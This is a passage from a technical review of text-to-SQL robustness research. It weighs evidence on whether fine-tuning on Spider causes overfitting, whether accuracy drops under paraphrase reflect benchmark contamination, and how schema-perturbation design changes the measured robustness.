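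Models of the same three sizes trained without the hints had lower initial scores, between 38.5% and 45.2%, but none lost more than 0.9 points. At every size, they ended up 2 to 3 points ahead of the models that had learned to use the hints.

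## Does fine-tuning on a benchmark cost robustness?

The overfitting hypothesis is that a model fine-tuned on Spider learns patterns that work only on Spider. If so, fine-tuning should improve accuracy on Spider's own questions (Δ_in) more than on altered ones (Δ_out), widening the gap between the two scores. A stronger version predicts that Δ_out < 0, meaning that the model does worse on altered questions than it did before fine-tuning.

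Testing either version requires scores from the same base model before and after fine-tuning. In *VCoT-SQL*'s tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct dropped 11 points on Spider-Syn before any fine-tuning, so a drop of that size in a fine-tuned model may not be an effect of fine-tuning.

Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning can still hide overfitting. Fine-tuning also teaches a weak model to write SQL that runs, which raises its scores on both the original and perturbed benchmarks and can mask a loss of robustness. And an "untuned" model's pre-training data may have included Spider's training examples, in which case the comparison measures only the effect of training on them again.

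### A fine-tuned model and a prompted one

The best-known comparison on Dr.Spider sets the fine-tuned PICARD against the prompted Codex. Chang and colleagues report these results:

| Test sets | PICARD, accuracy | Codex, accuracy | PICARD, relative robustness | Codex, relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database (3) | 78.9% → 55.0% | 72.6% → 60.7% | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| Question (9) | 76.0% → 65.0% | 75.3% → 60.8% | 82.0% | 77.3% |
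| Query (5) | 76.3% → 74.0% | 74.6% → 73.1% | 93.3% | 91.6% |
| All 17 | 76.6% → 65.9% | 74.6% → 64.4% | 83.0% | 81.9% |

The database results are what the overfitting hypothesis predicts. Codex is 6.3 points behind PICARD before the databases are perturbed and 5.7 points ahead afterward. The question results go against the hypothesis. If PICARD depends on the wording of Spider's annotators, rewording the questions should hurt it more than Codex, but this happens only on Value-synonym, where PICARD kept 69.2% of its correct answers and Codex kept 78.6%.

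Codex may have been at a disadvantage on the question sets because it hadn't learned the annotators' conventions, a problem unrelated to language. When a paraphrase doesn't specify which column to return, PICARD can follow the conventions in the annotators' queries it was trained on, but Codex has to guess. Fine-tuning can therefore raise scores on the perturbed sets by teaching these conventions, and that part of the gain would disappear on a benchmark with other annotators.

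Neither Codex nor PICARD is more robust on every kind of perturbation. The difference between them can't be attributed to fine-tuning, because they also differ in architecture and pre-training data.

### Which "before" score?

More recent papers include results for both fine-tuned models and their base models. The two scores often come from different set-ups, so many of these pairs don't provide the comparison the hypothesis needs.

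ROUTE is a method that fine-tunes a model on several related tasks, including schema linking. Its version of Llama3-8B scores 86.0% on Spider, 74.6% on Spider-DK, 77.4% on Spider-Syn and 80.9% on Spider-Realistic. Both *VCoT-SQL* and *SPFT-SQL* print these same four numbers, but their scores for the untuned Llama3-8B differ, so ROUTE's gain depends on which paper supplies the baseline:

| Untuned score from | Spider | Spider-DK | Spider-Syn | Spider-Realistic |
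|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VCoT-SQL* | +16.7 | +17.4 | +14.8 | +8.1 |
| *SPFT-SQL* | +13.7 | +17.2 | +17.1 | +18.9 |

Measured against the first paper's baseline, ROUTE gains only half as much on Spider-Realistic as on Spider, which looks like overfitting. Against the second paper's baseline, it gains more on every variant than on Spider. Most of the disagreement comes from the untuned model's score on Spider-Realistic, which is 72.8% in the first paper and 62.0% in the second.

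*VCoT-SQL* filters the schema before giving it to an untuned model, while ROUTE's scores probably come from its own set-up. So this pair isn't matched, and the 8.1 points are poor evidence of overfitting. In both versions, though, fine-tuning made a weak model much better on all three variants, which counts against the stronger form of the hypothesis for models like this one.

Fine-tuning seems to have hurt XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-7B on Spider-Realistic. In *VCoT-SQL*'s table, it scores 3.3 points lower than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on that benchmark, but 4.6 points higher on Spider, 2.2 on Spider-DK and 4.4 on Spider-Syn. Both models received filtered schemas. The name suggests that XiYanSQL started from a Qwen code model, but *VCoT-SQL* does not identify which one, so this pair isn't confirmed as matched either.

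The 3.3 points equal about 17 of Spider-Realistic's 508 questions. Part of the difference between +4.6 and −3.3 could also come from how Deng and colleagues selected those questions. Spider-Syn covers the whole development set, so it is the best of the three variants for comparing gains.

### Six models before and after plain fine-tuning

*SPFT-SQL* has the largest set of comparisons using the same base model. It tested six open models before and after ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of questions and queries, as baselines for its own method. The table gives the change in execution accuracy in percentage points.

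| Base model | Spider | Spider-Syn | Spider-Realistic | Spider-DK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +11.6 | +9.5 | +11.6 | +5.4 |
| Llama3-8B | +7.2 | +6.1 | +9.1 | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | +4.4 | +3.3 | +4.4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | +1.0 | −5.9 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +5.6 | +3.5 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| Average | +4.9 | +2.5 | +3.9 | +1.5 |

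All six models gained less (or lost more) on both Spider-Syn and Spider-DK than on Spider, which is the best support for the weaker version of the hypothesis. The differences are mostly small, and the six results aren't independent, since all the models answered the same questions and four belong to one family. But such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be only noise.

The stronger claim holds only for some models. The two weakest, DeepSeek-7B and Llama3-8B, improved on every benchmark after fine-tuning. The clearest loss was in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which dropped 5.9 points on Spider-Syn, or about 61 questions, while its Spider score rose slightly. A model that already writes good SQL has less to gain from fine-tuning, so any harm is easier to see.

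*VCoT-SQL* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct in much the same way, on the original Spider and BIRD training sets, and used its schema filter both before and after fine-tuning. Its result for Spider-Syn was the opposite, a gain of 3.2 points compared with 0.3 on Spider. The model also gained 2.7 points on Spider-DK but lost 1.4 on Spider-Realistic, about seven questions.

The two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen models score almost the same on Spider, 82.9% in *SPFT-SQL* and 82.6% in *VCoT-SQL*, but 68.3% and 74.5% on Spider-Syn. That 6.2-point gap is larger than the effect of fine-tuning in either paper, so details of the set-up seem to matter more for robustness than the decision to fine-tune. The schema filter or the training data could explain the gap. *SPFT-SQL* describes its data only as "five training sets", so its models may also have trained on Spider-Syn's training questions.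 If they did, their small gains on Spider-Syn would be even more surprising.

In *VCoT-SQL*'s tests, GPT-4o, which the team prompted but did not fine-tune, scored 81.9% on Spider and 74.2% on Spider-Syn, a loss of 7.7 points. The fine-tuned Qwen model lost 8.1 points, so most of its drop probably comes from something other than fine-tuning, such as harder questions or synonyms that no longer fit the gold query.

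### More synthetic data, fewer synonyms

If training on Spider-like data makes a model less robust, training on more of it should reduce robustness further. *SPFT-SQL* provides a rough test of this because its method adds synthetic examples in several rounds. The method fills query templates from the training data with columns and values from the databases, and a second model then writes a question for each query.

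With 1,000 synthetic examples per round, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 86.5% on Spider and 76.8% on Spider-Syn. With 10,000, it scored 86.0% and 72.4%. The Spider score barely changed, so testing on Spider alone would have missed the 4.4-point drop on Spider-Syn, which tests synonyms.

One explanation, incomplete at best, is that a question written from a finished query tends to repeat the query's column names, so more such examples strengthen the model's tendency to match words. Spider-Realistic also removes column names, but the score there rose slightly, from 82.1% to 82.5%. Even with 10,000 examples per round, the model did better on every variant than before any fine-tuning.

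### Gemini 2.5 and the missing two questions

Solanki, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning on Spider made a large commercial model overfit. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the cheaper Flash-Lite on 600 Spider questions, weighted towards difficult ones, and tested Flash again on the 40 most complex.

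| Model | Questions | Before | After | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 600 | 73.17% | 72.50% | −4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 600 | 73.00% | 73.83% | +5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 62.5% | 57.5% | −2 |

They take the drop on complex questions as a sign of overfitting. They hypothesize that the model began recalling query templates from its training data instead of reasoning through the schema.

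A difference of two questions is too small to show that fine-tuning reduces robustness. Even if fine-tuning had spoiled exactly two answers and fixed none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.5. For the loss of four answers out of 600, the p-value is at least 0.125. Flash-Lite gained five answers.

The study also lacks the comparison that could reveal overfitting, because Solanki and colleagues tested only questions from Spider's own development set and no altered ones. Overfitting to Spider should raise the Spider score, or at least leave it higher than the score on altered questions. The results do suggest that plain fine-tuning on Spider brings such a model little benefit.

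*SPFT-SQL* also uses "overfitting" loosely when it discusses SPIN, an earlier self-play method that trains a model to prefer the reference answer over its own earlier output. SPIN lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 83.5% to 78.0% on Spider and from 68.0% to 61.8% on Spider-DK. *SPFT-SQL* also attributes the decline to SPIN treating all the model's own queries as wrong, including the correct ones. This is a likelier cause than overfitting, since the model got worse on both benchmarks.

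Solanki and colleagues found that fine-tuning had a large benefit for a small model. Qwen-7B-Chat's accuracy rose from 36.17% to 45.33% with plain fine-tuning, and to 54.50% when the training examples included written-out reasoning. Fine-tuning with reasoning cut the number of queries that failed to run from 223 to 106 and raised the number of correct answers from 217 to 327. The number of queries that ran but gave a wrong result barely changed, from 160 to 167. The net gain can therefore be explained by the model writing more queries that run, a skill that should carry over to other databases.

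The further gain from reasoning is hard to interpret because Solanki and colleagues also trained that version for five passes over the data instead of three and doubled the size of its adapter, the small set of extra weights that this kind of fine-tuning adjusts.

### Learning from written-out reasoning

*VCoT-SQL* tests reasoning with better controls, using one base model and the same schema filter throughout. A language model wrote a clause-by-clause explanation of the query in each training example. The team trained one version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on unchecked explanations and another on explanations that had passed several automatic checks.

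| Training data | Spider | Spider-DK | Spider-Syn | Spider-Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 80.9% |
| Questions and queries only | 82.6% | 73.6% | 74.5% | 79.5% |
| With unchecked reasoning | 84.4% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| With checked reasoning | 85.3% | 76.8% | 77.6% | 82.7% |

Compared with plain fine-tuning, unchecked reasoning added 1.8 points on Spider but at most half a point on any variant. Overfitting would produce this pattern, although the differences are small. Checking the reasoning reversed the pattern, adding 0.9 points on Spider and 2.6 to 3.3 on the variants. Compared with the untuned model, the final version gained 3.0 points on Spider, 5.9 on Spider-DK and 6.3 on Spider-Syn, but only 1.8 on Spider-Realistic.

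Fine-tuning on Spider and BIRD can raise accuracy more on altered questions than on the originals. The limited room for improvement on Spider, where many items are faulty, may explain some of the difference.

The checks may have helped the fine-tuned model partly by removing annotators' mistakes from its training data. The model that wrote the explanations was told to correct any gold query it thought was wrong, and the checks dropped an example if the explanation's final query returned a different result from the gold query. Together, these rules would remove many examples with faulty annotations, and only 9,146 of about 18,000 examples remained. Training on the same 9,146 questions and queries without the reasoning would separate the effect of cleaner data from the effect of the reasoning.

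*OmniSQL* (2025) used far more data. Its team generated 2.5 million examples with reasoning over 16,583 synthetic databases, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on them together with Spider and BIRD. One might expect such variety to protect against habits specific to Spider. But in *VCoT-SQL*'s table, the 7-billion-parameter OmniSQL model scores 86.2% on Spider, 76.1% on Spider-DK, 77.3% on Spider-Syn and 81.9% on Spider-Realistic. That is within a point of the model trained on 9,146 checked examples on all four sets. (*OmniSQL*'s own figures for these sets mix two metrics, test-suite accuracy for three of them and ordinary execution accuracy for Spider-DK, so they are a poor guide to how much accuracy the model loses.)

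### Rewarding the right result

Reinforcement learning removes one obvious cause of overfitting, because the model doesn't have to copy the annotators' queries. In *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 queries for each training question. A query earned a reward of 1 if its result matched the gold query's, 0.1 if it ran but returned a different result, and 0 otherwise. Training then made the queries with above-average rewards more likely.

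A model trained this way can still learn the annotators' conventions about which columns to return, because a result with other columns scores only 0.1. A wrong query can still get full marks by luck, as it can with execution accuracy.

Their results on Spider-DK come from models that started as OmniSQL-7B:

| Reinforcement learning on | Spider test set | Spider-DK |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
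| BIRD, Spider and synthetic data | 88.2% | 79.1% |

Adding Spider and synthetic data to the training data seems to help more with altered questions than with ordinary ones, but contamination could easily explain the 2.8-point gain on Spider-DK, which is about 15 questions. The Spider data included 985 of the 1,034 development questions, and Spider-DK is made from the development set. About half of Spider-DK's 535 questions are unchanged originals, so the model had probably trained on most of those.

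The BIRD-only model, a cleaner case, scores 76.3% on Spider-DK, almost the same as the 76.1% that *VCoT-SQL* lists for OmniSQL-7B before reinforcement learning. This suggests that the reward neither harmed robustness on Spider-DK nor clearly improved it. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) also lists the OmniSQL starting point among the reasons for Arctic's high scores, so they can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

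SQL-R1, which also uses reinforcement learning, scored 76.7% on Spider-Syn with 7 billion parameters. *SQLoom* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists its Spider score as 87.6%. Compared with the untuned Qwen model's scores in *VCoT-SQL*, SQL-R1 gained 5.3 points on Spider and 5.4 on Spider-Syn. Compared with those in *SPFT-SQL*, it gained 4.1 and 6.9. Neither comparison suggests overfitting, but neither is like for like, because the 87.6% comes from generating several queries and choosing the most common result, an advantage the untuned model did not have.

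### Learning from near misses

SQLoom, Fu and colleagues' own method, gives the smallest losses of any in this group. It trains a model to prefer correct queries over wrong ones that differ in a single place, such as `> 2` where the question says "at least two". It raised Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, from 62.9% to 88.7% on Spider, and the trained model lost at most 0.6 points on any of the three variants. In the same tests, prompted systems that call a large model several times lost 8.8 to 12.1 points on Spider-DK.

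Plain fine-tuning on the same training data scored 8.8 points lower on Spider's test set, so the training objective matters for accuracy. Its effect on robustness is less certain, because Fu and colleagues also corrected 378 Spider annotations and averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, a technique meant to preserve the original model's abilities. The objective, the corrections or the averaging could have improved robustness.

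The model's input also included similar solved questions about the same database. If these included the original version of an altered question, the model could have reused the original's query, and a loss of 0.6 points would be weak evidence of robustness.

### Forgetting how to use examples

Fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's ability to use solved examples in its prompt, which often improve its answers before fine-tuning. None of these scores measure this ability. It matters in practice because a company could add corrected queries to the prompt whenever the system makes a mistake, instead of retraining it.

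Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, found that fine-tuning often damages a model's ability to use examples in its input, even when the training inputs contain examples. In their text-to-SQL experiment on BIRD, they trained some models with randomly chosen examples in the input and others with none. When a test question came with a closely related solved example, the models trained with random examples did worse than those trained with none. Their translation experiments suggest that, because the examples were rarely relevant during training, the models gradually learned to ignore them.

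Training only on closely related examples had the opposite problem in translation, where models did worse when no close match was available and were more likely to copy from the examples. Malu and colleagues got the best text-to-SQL results at every level of similarity by mixing three kinds of input: some with random examples, some with close matches, and some with one related example among several random ones.

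## Does a fall under rewording show that a model has memorised the benchmark?

A fall under rewording does not by itself show memorisation, because a model that has stored nothing but copes badly with unfamiliar phrasing will also do worse. Several research groups have reworded benchmark questions, or written new ones, to test for memorisation, since a model that had stored Spider's questions along with their gold queries would do best on the original wording.

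Fine-tuning on Spider doesn't show a model the development answers, because the training questions are about other databases. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) relies on this when it describes Spider's separate databases as a test of generalisation "rather than memorization". This holds for fine-tuning, but a large language model may have seen the development set, including the gold queries, in pre-training. The T5 models tested in Dr.Spider may not have seen it.

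A model might also have memorised a database's tables and columns, or the way Spider's annotators tended to write queries, without memorising any particular query. Rewording the questions would leave this information intact.

### A dataset that crawlers can't read

An early test came from Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL*. They compared GPT-3.5's results on Spider's development set with its results on Termite, a dataset they wrote themselves, with 202 questions about 10 databases. They matched it to Spider in the size of the tables, the share of abbreviated column names and the definition of difficulty. To keep it out of future training data, they distribute it in encrypted form. (The paper prints the password, which should stop a crawler but not a person.)

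In a test of whether Termite is harder than Spider, ten people who know SQL answered 20 questions from each by picking the right query out of three. They averaged 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite. Picking a query is much easier than writing one, so scores this high could hide a moderate difference in difficulty.

They first tested whether GPT-3.5 had memorised the databases. They hid a quarter of the column names in each table, removed the sample rows, and asked the model to supply the missing names. On average, it got 33.4% of them exactly right on Spider and 13.2% on Termite. It got every name right for two Spider databases.

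This is fair but inconclusive evidence that GPT-3.5 had seen some of Spider's schemas. The gap is only about twice its standard error, because the results vary so much between databases. A model can also guess many column names from the rest of the table. Several of Termite's databases have Italian names, such as `farmacia` and `voli`, so its columns may be harder to guess than Spider's even for a model that had seen neither benchmark.

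Knowing a schema doesn't necessarily raise the score. Across the 19 Spider databases for which the paper gives both recall and accuracy, the correlation between the two is only about 0.1 for medium questions. On `singer`, GPT-3.5 recovered none of the hidden names but answered every easy and medium question correctly. On `concert_singer`, it recovered 78% of the names and answered 62.5% of the medium questions correctly. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), a study of contamination in tabular data, argues that signs of verbatim recall are often too coarse to show that a benchmark score is inflated.

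Ranaldi and colleagues used a second probe, adversarial table disconnection, to test whether remembering a database helps a model's accuracy. They removed the declared links between tables, which tell a model which columns to join. They also removed the sample rows, because matching values would reveal the links. A model that remembered the Spider databases could supply the missing links itself, so it should lose less accuracy on Spider than on Termite. The table gives accuracy before and after the removal, averaged over databases.

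| Difficulty | Spider | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1% → 91.1% | 74.0% → 62.0% |
| Medium | 77.2% → 72.7% | 67.1% → 63.7% |
| Hard | 48.8% → 48.7% | 28.3% → 22.7% |
| Extra hard | 30.9% → 29.0% | 31.1% → 29.0% |

Even before the removal, GPT-3.5 did 10 to 20 points worse on Termite, except on the hardest questions, where there was no gap. Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that memorisation plays a crucial role in its performance.

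The losses after disconnection are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. On medium questions, the model lost slightly more accuracy on Spider than on Termite. The 12-point loss on easy Termite questions is 6 questions out of 50. Missing links between tables can't have caused it, because easy queries use only one table, but the missing sample rows could have. On hard questions, accuracy changed for only three of Termite's ten databases, and for one of those it rose from 0% to 50%.

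The gap between the two datasets is harder to dismiss, but the comparison covers only one model. If a model that had never seen Spider also did worse on Termite, the likelier explanation would be that Termite is harder.

### Ten rewordings of every question

*SPENCE*, published in April 2026 by a team at Oracle, keeps the databases and gold queries fixed and changes only the questions. GPT-5 wrote ten new versions of each question in the development sets of Spider, BIRD and two conversational datasets, SParC and CoSQL. For the conversational datasets, the team reworded only the last question of each dialogue.

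The team ranked the ten versions by how far their grammar is from the original's, from 1 (closest) to 10 (furthest). A parser turns each sentence into a dependency tree, in which every word is attached to the word it depends on. In "How many singers do we have?", "singers" is attached to "have". The tree edit distance between two sentences is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one tree into the other. Changing that question to "How many singers are recorded in the database?" keeps "how many singers", but replaces "have" with "recorded" and adds "in the database". A filter based on similarity of meaning removed versions whose meaning differed too much from the original's.

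Two open models from OpenAI, two Llama models, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini then answered the original and reworded questions. On Spider, all six lost accuracy from rank 1 onwards, and by ranks 8 to 10 they had each lost more than 10 to 15 points.

The team measured the trend with Kendall's tau. Ten ranks form 45 pairs. For each pair, one checks whether accuracy, relative to the original questions, is higher or lower at the more distant rank:

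τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / 45

A tau of −1 means that accuracy falls at every step, and 0 means no trend. Three of the models have a tau of −0.91 on Spider, meaning that accuracy falls in 43 pairs and rises in 2.

| Benchmark | Released | Where accuracy starts to fall | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | rank 1 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | rank 4 | −0.76 |
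| CoSQL | October 2019 | around rank 6 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | no clear fall | −0.35 |

For individual models, tau lies between about −0.6 and −0.95 on the three older benchmarks. On BIRD the confidence interval includes zero for five of the six models. Older benchmarks have had more time to end up in training data, so the team reads this pattern as a sign of contamination. In its view, a general weakness with paraphrases would have produced similar falls on all four benchmarks.

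The team also tested several other explanations:

- **Length.** The distant versions are hardly longer than the close ones.
- **Shared words.** For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy still falls with rank among versions that share a similar proportion of words with the original.
- **Schema words.** In the failures the team inspected, the reworded question still contained the words that point to the right tables and columns.
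- **Randomness.** Two models showed the same trend when the team turned off random sampling.
- **Changed meaning.** Annotators compared 300 rewordings of Spider questions with the originals and judged more than 85% equivalent, with no clear difference between ranks 1, 5 and 10.
- **The paraphraser.** When Llama 4 Maverick wrote the Spider versions instead of GPT-5, accuracy still fell with rank.

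The last check shows that GPT-5's style does not explain all of the fall, though it may explain a good part of it. With Llama's versions, the three models tested lost only 6 to 8 points at rank 10. The paper calls the slopes comparable.

### The same curve without memory

Tau measures how consistently accuracy falls, not by how much. A model that lost a tenth of a point at each rank would have the same tau, −1, as one that lost two points at each rank. The step from −0.71 on CoSQL to −0.89 on Spider therefore can't show that models remember Spider better. BIRD's −0.35 also isn't very near zero, since accuracy still falls in about 30 of the 45 pairs.

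The benchmarks in the table are also not all independent. SParC and CoSQL reuse Spider's databases, and many of the same people made all three within about a year. Ordering the benchmarks by age therefore mostly compares one family of datasets with BIRD.

BIRD differs from that family in ways that could hide a fall in accuracy. According to the printed prompt, GPT-5 wrote the new versions of BIRD's questions from the schema and the gold query, without the original question. If the original was vague or didn't match its gold query, a model could be more likely to be marked correct on the new version. Audits of BIRD's annotations have found many such examples.

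In one example from the paper, a BIRD question asks how many active and closed "District Community Day Schools" there are in Alpine County. All ten reworded versions ask about active and closed schools in general, presumably because the gold query leaves out the type of school. If so, a model that answered the original question correctly would get no credit, but it could easily match the gold query on the reworded versions. Rewordings that fix such mismatches would raise accuracy on BIRD's reworded questions and offset whatever the models lost to unusual phrasing.

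The human check covered only Spider, and with 100 pairs at each rank it could miss a difference of nearly 10 points between ranks. If 15% of the reworded versions had a different meaning, a model with 77% accuracy could lose up to 11 or 12 points for that reason alone.

One original question in the paper asks for "all distinct countries" of singers above age 20. The version at rank 8 asks "From how many unique countries" such singers come, which calls for a number instead of a list. The model wrote a query that counts the countries, and the paper presents this as a failure. Other versions replaced "distinct" with "unique" or "different", and the model then left out `DISTINCT`. Those are real errors, but the original question contained the SQL keyword, so a model could have got it right by copying the word.

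The curve on Spider doesn't fit the paper's own description of contamination very well. The paper defines contamination-like behaviour as accuracy that stays unusually stable under small changes, then falls sharply under larger ones. SParC and CoSQL show roughly that pattern, but on Spider, supposedly the most contaminated of the four benchmarks, accuracy starts falling with the version closest to the original.

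Three members of the team, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth, had used the same prompt in an earlier paper, *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025), but drew a different conclusion. They found similar losses on Spider and attributed them to brittleness, meaning that the models are too sensitive to wording. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* follows this interpretation and recommends training on such paraphrases to reduce brittleness.

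Several of the 2025 results fit brittleness better than memory:

- Llama 3.1 lost 10.3 points with 405 billion parameters and 20.4 with 8 billion. Larger models generally memorise more, so memory would predict the opposite. (Each model wrote its own paraphrases, though, and the small model's were probably worse.)
- On FIBEN, a financial benchmark from 2020, Llama 3.3-70B did about equally well on original and reworded questions. FIBEN is older than BIRD, so age alone doesn't produce a fall. It is also much less widely used than Spider, which leaves some room for an explanation based on exposure.
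- On Spider, the same model lost 27.9 points on questions whose gold query sorts its results and only 5.2 on the rest. There is no obvious reason for a model to have memorised mainly the sorting queries.

Safarzadeh and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini ten attempts at each Spider question. At least one attempt was right for 81.3% of questions when all ten used the original wording, and for 84.6% when each used a different paraphrase. The model could therefore find the right query for most questions without seeing the original wording, although any single paraphrase was less reliable.

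The strongest reason for doubt is that an older model, RAT-SQL, lost accuracy despite having almost no opportunity to memorise the answers. The version tested in Dr.Spider used BERT, which was pre-trained on books and Wikipedia articles, and the model's fine-tuning data did not include the development set. It still lost about 7 points on Dr.Spider's plain rewordings and far more when a column or value no longer had its familiar name, so a fall of this size can happen without memorisation.

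### What a fair comparison would need

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, propose a way to separate contamination from difficulty. They define contamination by its effect, so a model counts as contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its results on a comparable set would predict. They distinguish three kinds of contamination, each of which needs its own comparison set. The last column applies their definitions to Spider.

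| Kind | The high score doesn't carry over to | Comparison set for Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | the same questions in other words | reworded development questions |
| Sample-specific | new questions of the same type | new questions and databases made by Spider's procedure |
| Benchmark-specific | other benchmarks for the same task | another text-to-SQL benchmark, such as BIRD |

They consider syntax-specific overfitting the worst kind, because the model has learned only the exact items. Benchmark-specific overfitting is the mildest and needs the most care, because two benchmarks always differ in other ways.

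A model may score lower on a comparison set only because that set is harder. To account for this, Dekoninck and colleagues run a group of reference models on both sets and fit a curve that predicts the benchmark score from the comparison score. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set, from which the curve predicts 37% on the benchmark. Its actual benchmark score is 72%, so they estimate that contamination added 35 points. This method reverses effective robustness by using the score on the altered questions to predict the score on the originals.

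By this standard, Termite comes close to a sample-specific comparison set, though different people wrote it. But Ranaldi and colleagues had no reference models to show how much harder it might be than Spider. *SPENCE* supplies a syntax-specific set and six models, all of whose scores fell on Spider. ConStat would flag a model only if its score fell more than the others' did. If all six had memorised Spider to the same degree, ConStat would flag none of them, so it needs at least some reference models that have not memorised Spider. OLMo, which is already in ConStat's reference group, is one candidate. Its developers publish its training data, so researchers could search the data for Spider before using OLMo as a reference.

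*ConStat* also shows that rewording can miss real contamination. The researchers deliberately trained models on test items from four general benchmarks, none of them about SQL. Their method caught 89% of the models trained on the exact items when it used reworded questions for comparison. When it used new questions instead, it caught 98% of all the contaminated models, including those trained only on rephrased items.

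On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models detected by rewording had an unfair advantage from training on the answers. The estimated advantage was on average 2.28 times as large when the researchers used new problems instead, because the models kept much of it when only the wording changed. Most of the models that the rewording test missed had seen the problems only once or in rephrased form, which Dekoninck and colleagues consider more likely in practice.

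None of the 20 well-known models in their reference group did unusually badly on reworded items, but they found five cases of sample-specific contamination, worth 3 to 8 points each. Stable accuracy under rewording is therefore poor evidence that a model never saw the test.

### Changing the answer instead of the words

Dr.Spider allows a different test, because five of its sets change the correct query. Suppose a model has stored the question about the 3 youngest winners together with its gold query, which ends in `LIMIT 3`. A request for the 5 youngest winners differs by one word, so it should readily trigger the stored query, but that output would be wrong. Reproducing a stored query still works after a rewording if the model recognises the question, but after a query change it fails unless the old and new queries happen to return the same result.

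The query changes reduced accuracy least, both for the models fine-tuned on Spider and for the prompted Codex, although recitation should make them the most damaging. Codex matters most here because it was trained on public code and may well have seen the development set. On average it kept 91.6% of its correct answers when the query changed. Nearly all of any answers it had originally produced by pure recitation should be among the 8.4% it lost, so recitation can explain at most about that share. On the set that includes the question about winners, Chang and colleagues found that Codex kept all of its roughly 115 correct answers.

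This rules out word-for-word recitation as the main source of Codex's score, but not subtler uses of memory, because each edit changes only one value, operator or sort direction in the query. A model could recall the stored query and insert the 5 from the edited question in the right place. It would pass all five sets even if it couldn't write the rest of the query itself. The model could also have remembered the schema, or the annotators' preferences about which columns to return, since the edits change neither.

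Detecting a remembered template would require new questions that need a different query structure, with another table or an extra condition. To detect a remembered database, one could write new questions about Spider's databases and equally hard ones about unpublished databases, then see whether the model does better on Spider's. One would again need reference models to check that the two sets are equally hard.

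The argument is also weaker for newer models. Codex was trained before Dr.Spider existed, so it can't have memorised the edited queries. A model trained since Dr.Spider's release in 2023 may have been trained on both the request for the 5 youngest winners and the query that ends in `LIMIT 5`, so a small drop on the edited queries could come from memorisation.

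## How does the design of a perturbation change the verdict?

Three research groups have tested DuoRAT, a simplified version of RAT-SQL, by renaming columns without changing the questions. The model lost anywhere from almost none to two-thirds of its accuracy.

| Test | Columns renamed | Result for DuoRAT |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Teql | only ones the gold query doesn't use | SQL changed for 1.4% of inputs |
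| Dr.Spider, Schema-synonym | at least one the gold query uses | execution accuracy 65.7% → 45.4% |
| ADVETA | every one the gold query uses | exact set match 69.9% → 23.8% |

(The model that Chang and colleagues call RAT-SQL runs on DuoRAT's code. ADVETA is the benchmark from *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation*.)

The groups trained separate copies of the model and scored them differently, but these differences can't explain why the first result is so much milder. Ma and Wang counted how often the model's SQL changed. If the SQL stays the same, its correctness does too, so exact set match can't have fallen by more than 1.4 points.

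Ma and Wang found that the SQL changed on 2.5% of inputs, averaged over eight kinds of schema edit. Chang and colleagues cite this as an average performance drop of 2.5 points, but the drop in accuracy could be smaller, since some of the changed queries were probably wrong before the edit.

### Columns the model can confuse

Renaming an unused column doesn't affect the match between the question and the right column, which explains most of the contrast between MT-Teql and Dr.Spider. But a column that doesn't appear in the gold query can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy.

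ADVETA's second test adds columns without renaming any, so the gold query stays the same. DuoRAT's exact set match fell from 69.9% to 36.4% on this test. When Ma and Wang added a column, DuoRAT's SQL changed for only 1.8% of inputs.

The two groups added very different columns. Ma and Wang took theirs from a knowledge graph, a database of everyday facts, in which a car has an engine. A table of cars might gain a column called `ENGINE_ID`, which few questions about cars would lead a model to pick. Pi and colleagues had annotators choose columns close in meaning to an existing one but not equivalent, such as profits next to sales. They also added a lookalike for each column in the gold query, whereas Ma and Wang added a single column. In Pi and colleagues' printed example, a table of students' scores gains a column called `Grade`, and a model asked for the top three scores sorts by `Grade`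 instead.

Larger schema changes can matter too. Ma and Wang split and merged tables in ways that should not affect the answer, and the SQL changed for 3.3% and 5.2% of inputs on average. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) compares complete alternative designs for the same data and finds that current language models' SQL and final answers differ substantially between them. Telling the models which entities the database describes and how they relate helped significantly, so some of the errors probably came from missing information.

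### One renamed column or all of them

Dr.Spider's synonyms come from ADVETA's dictionary, so the new names are about equally hard in both benchmarks. They differ mainly in how many new names each query involves.

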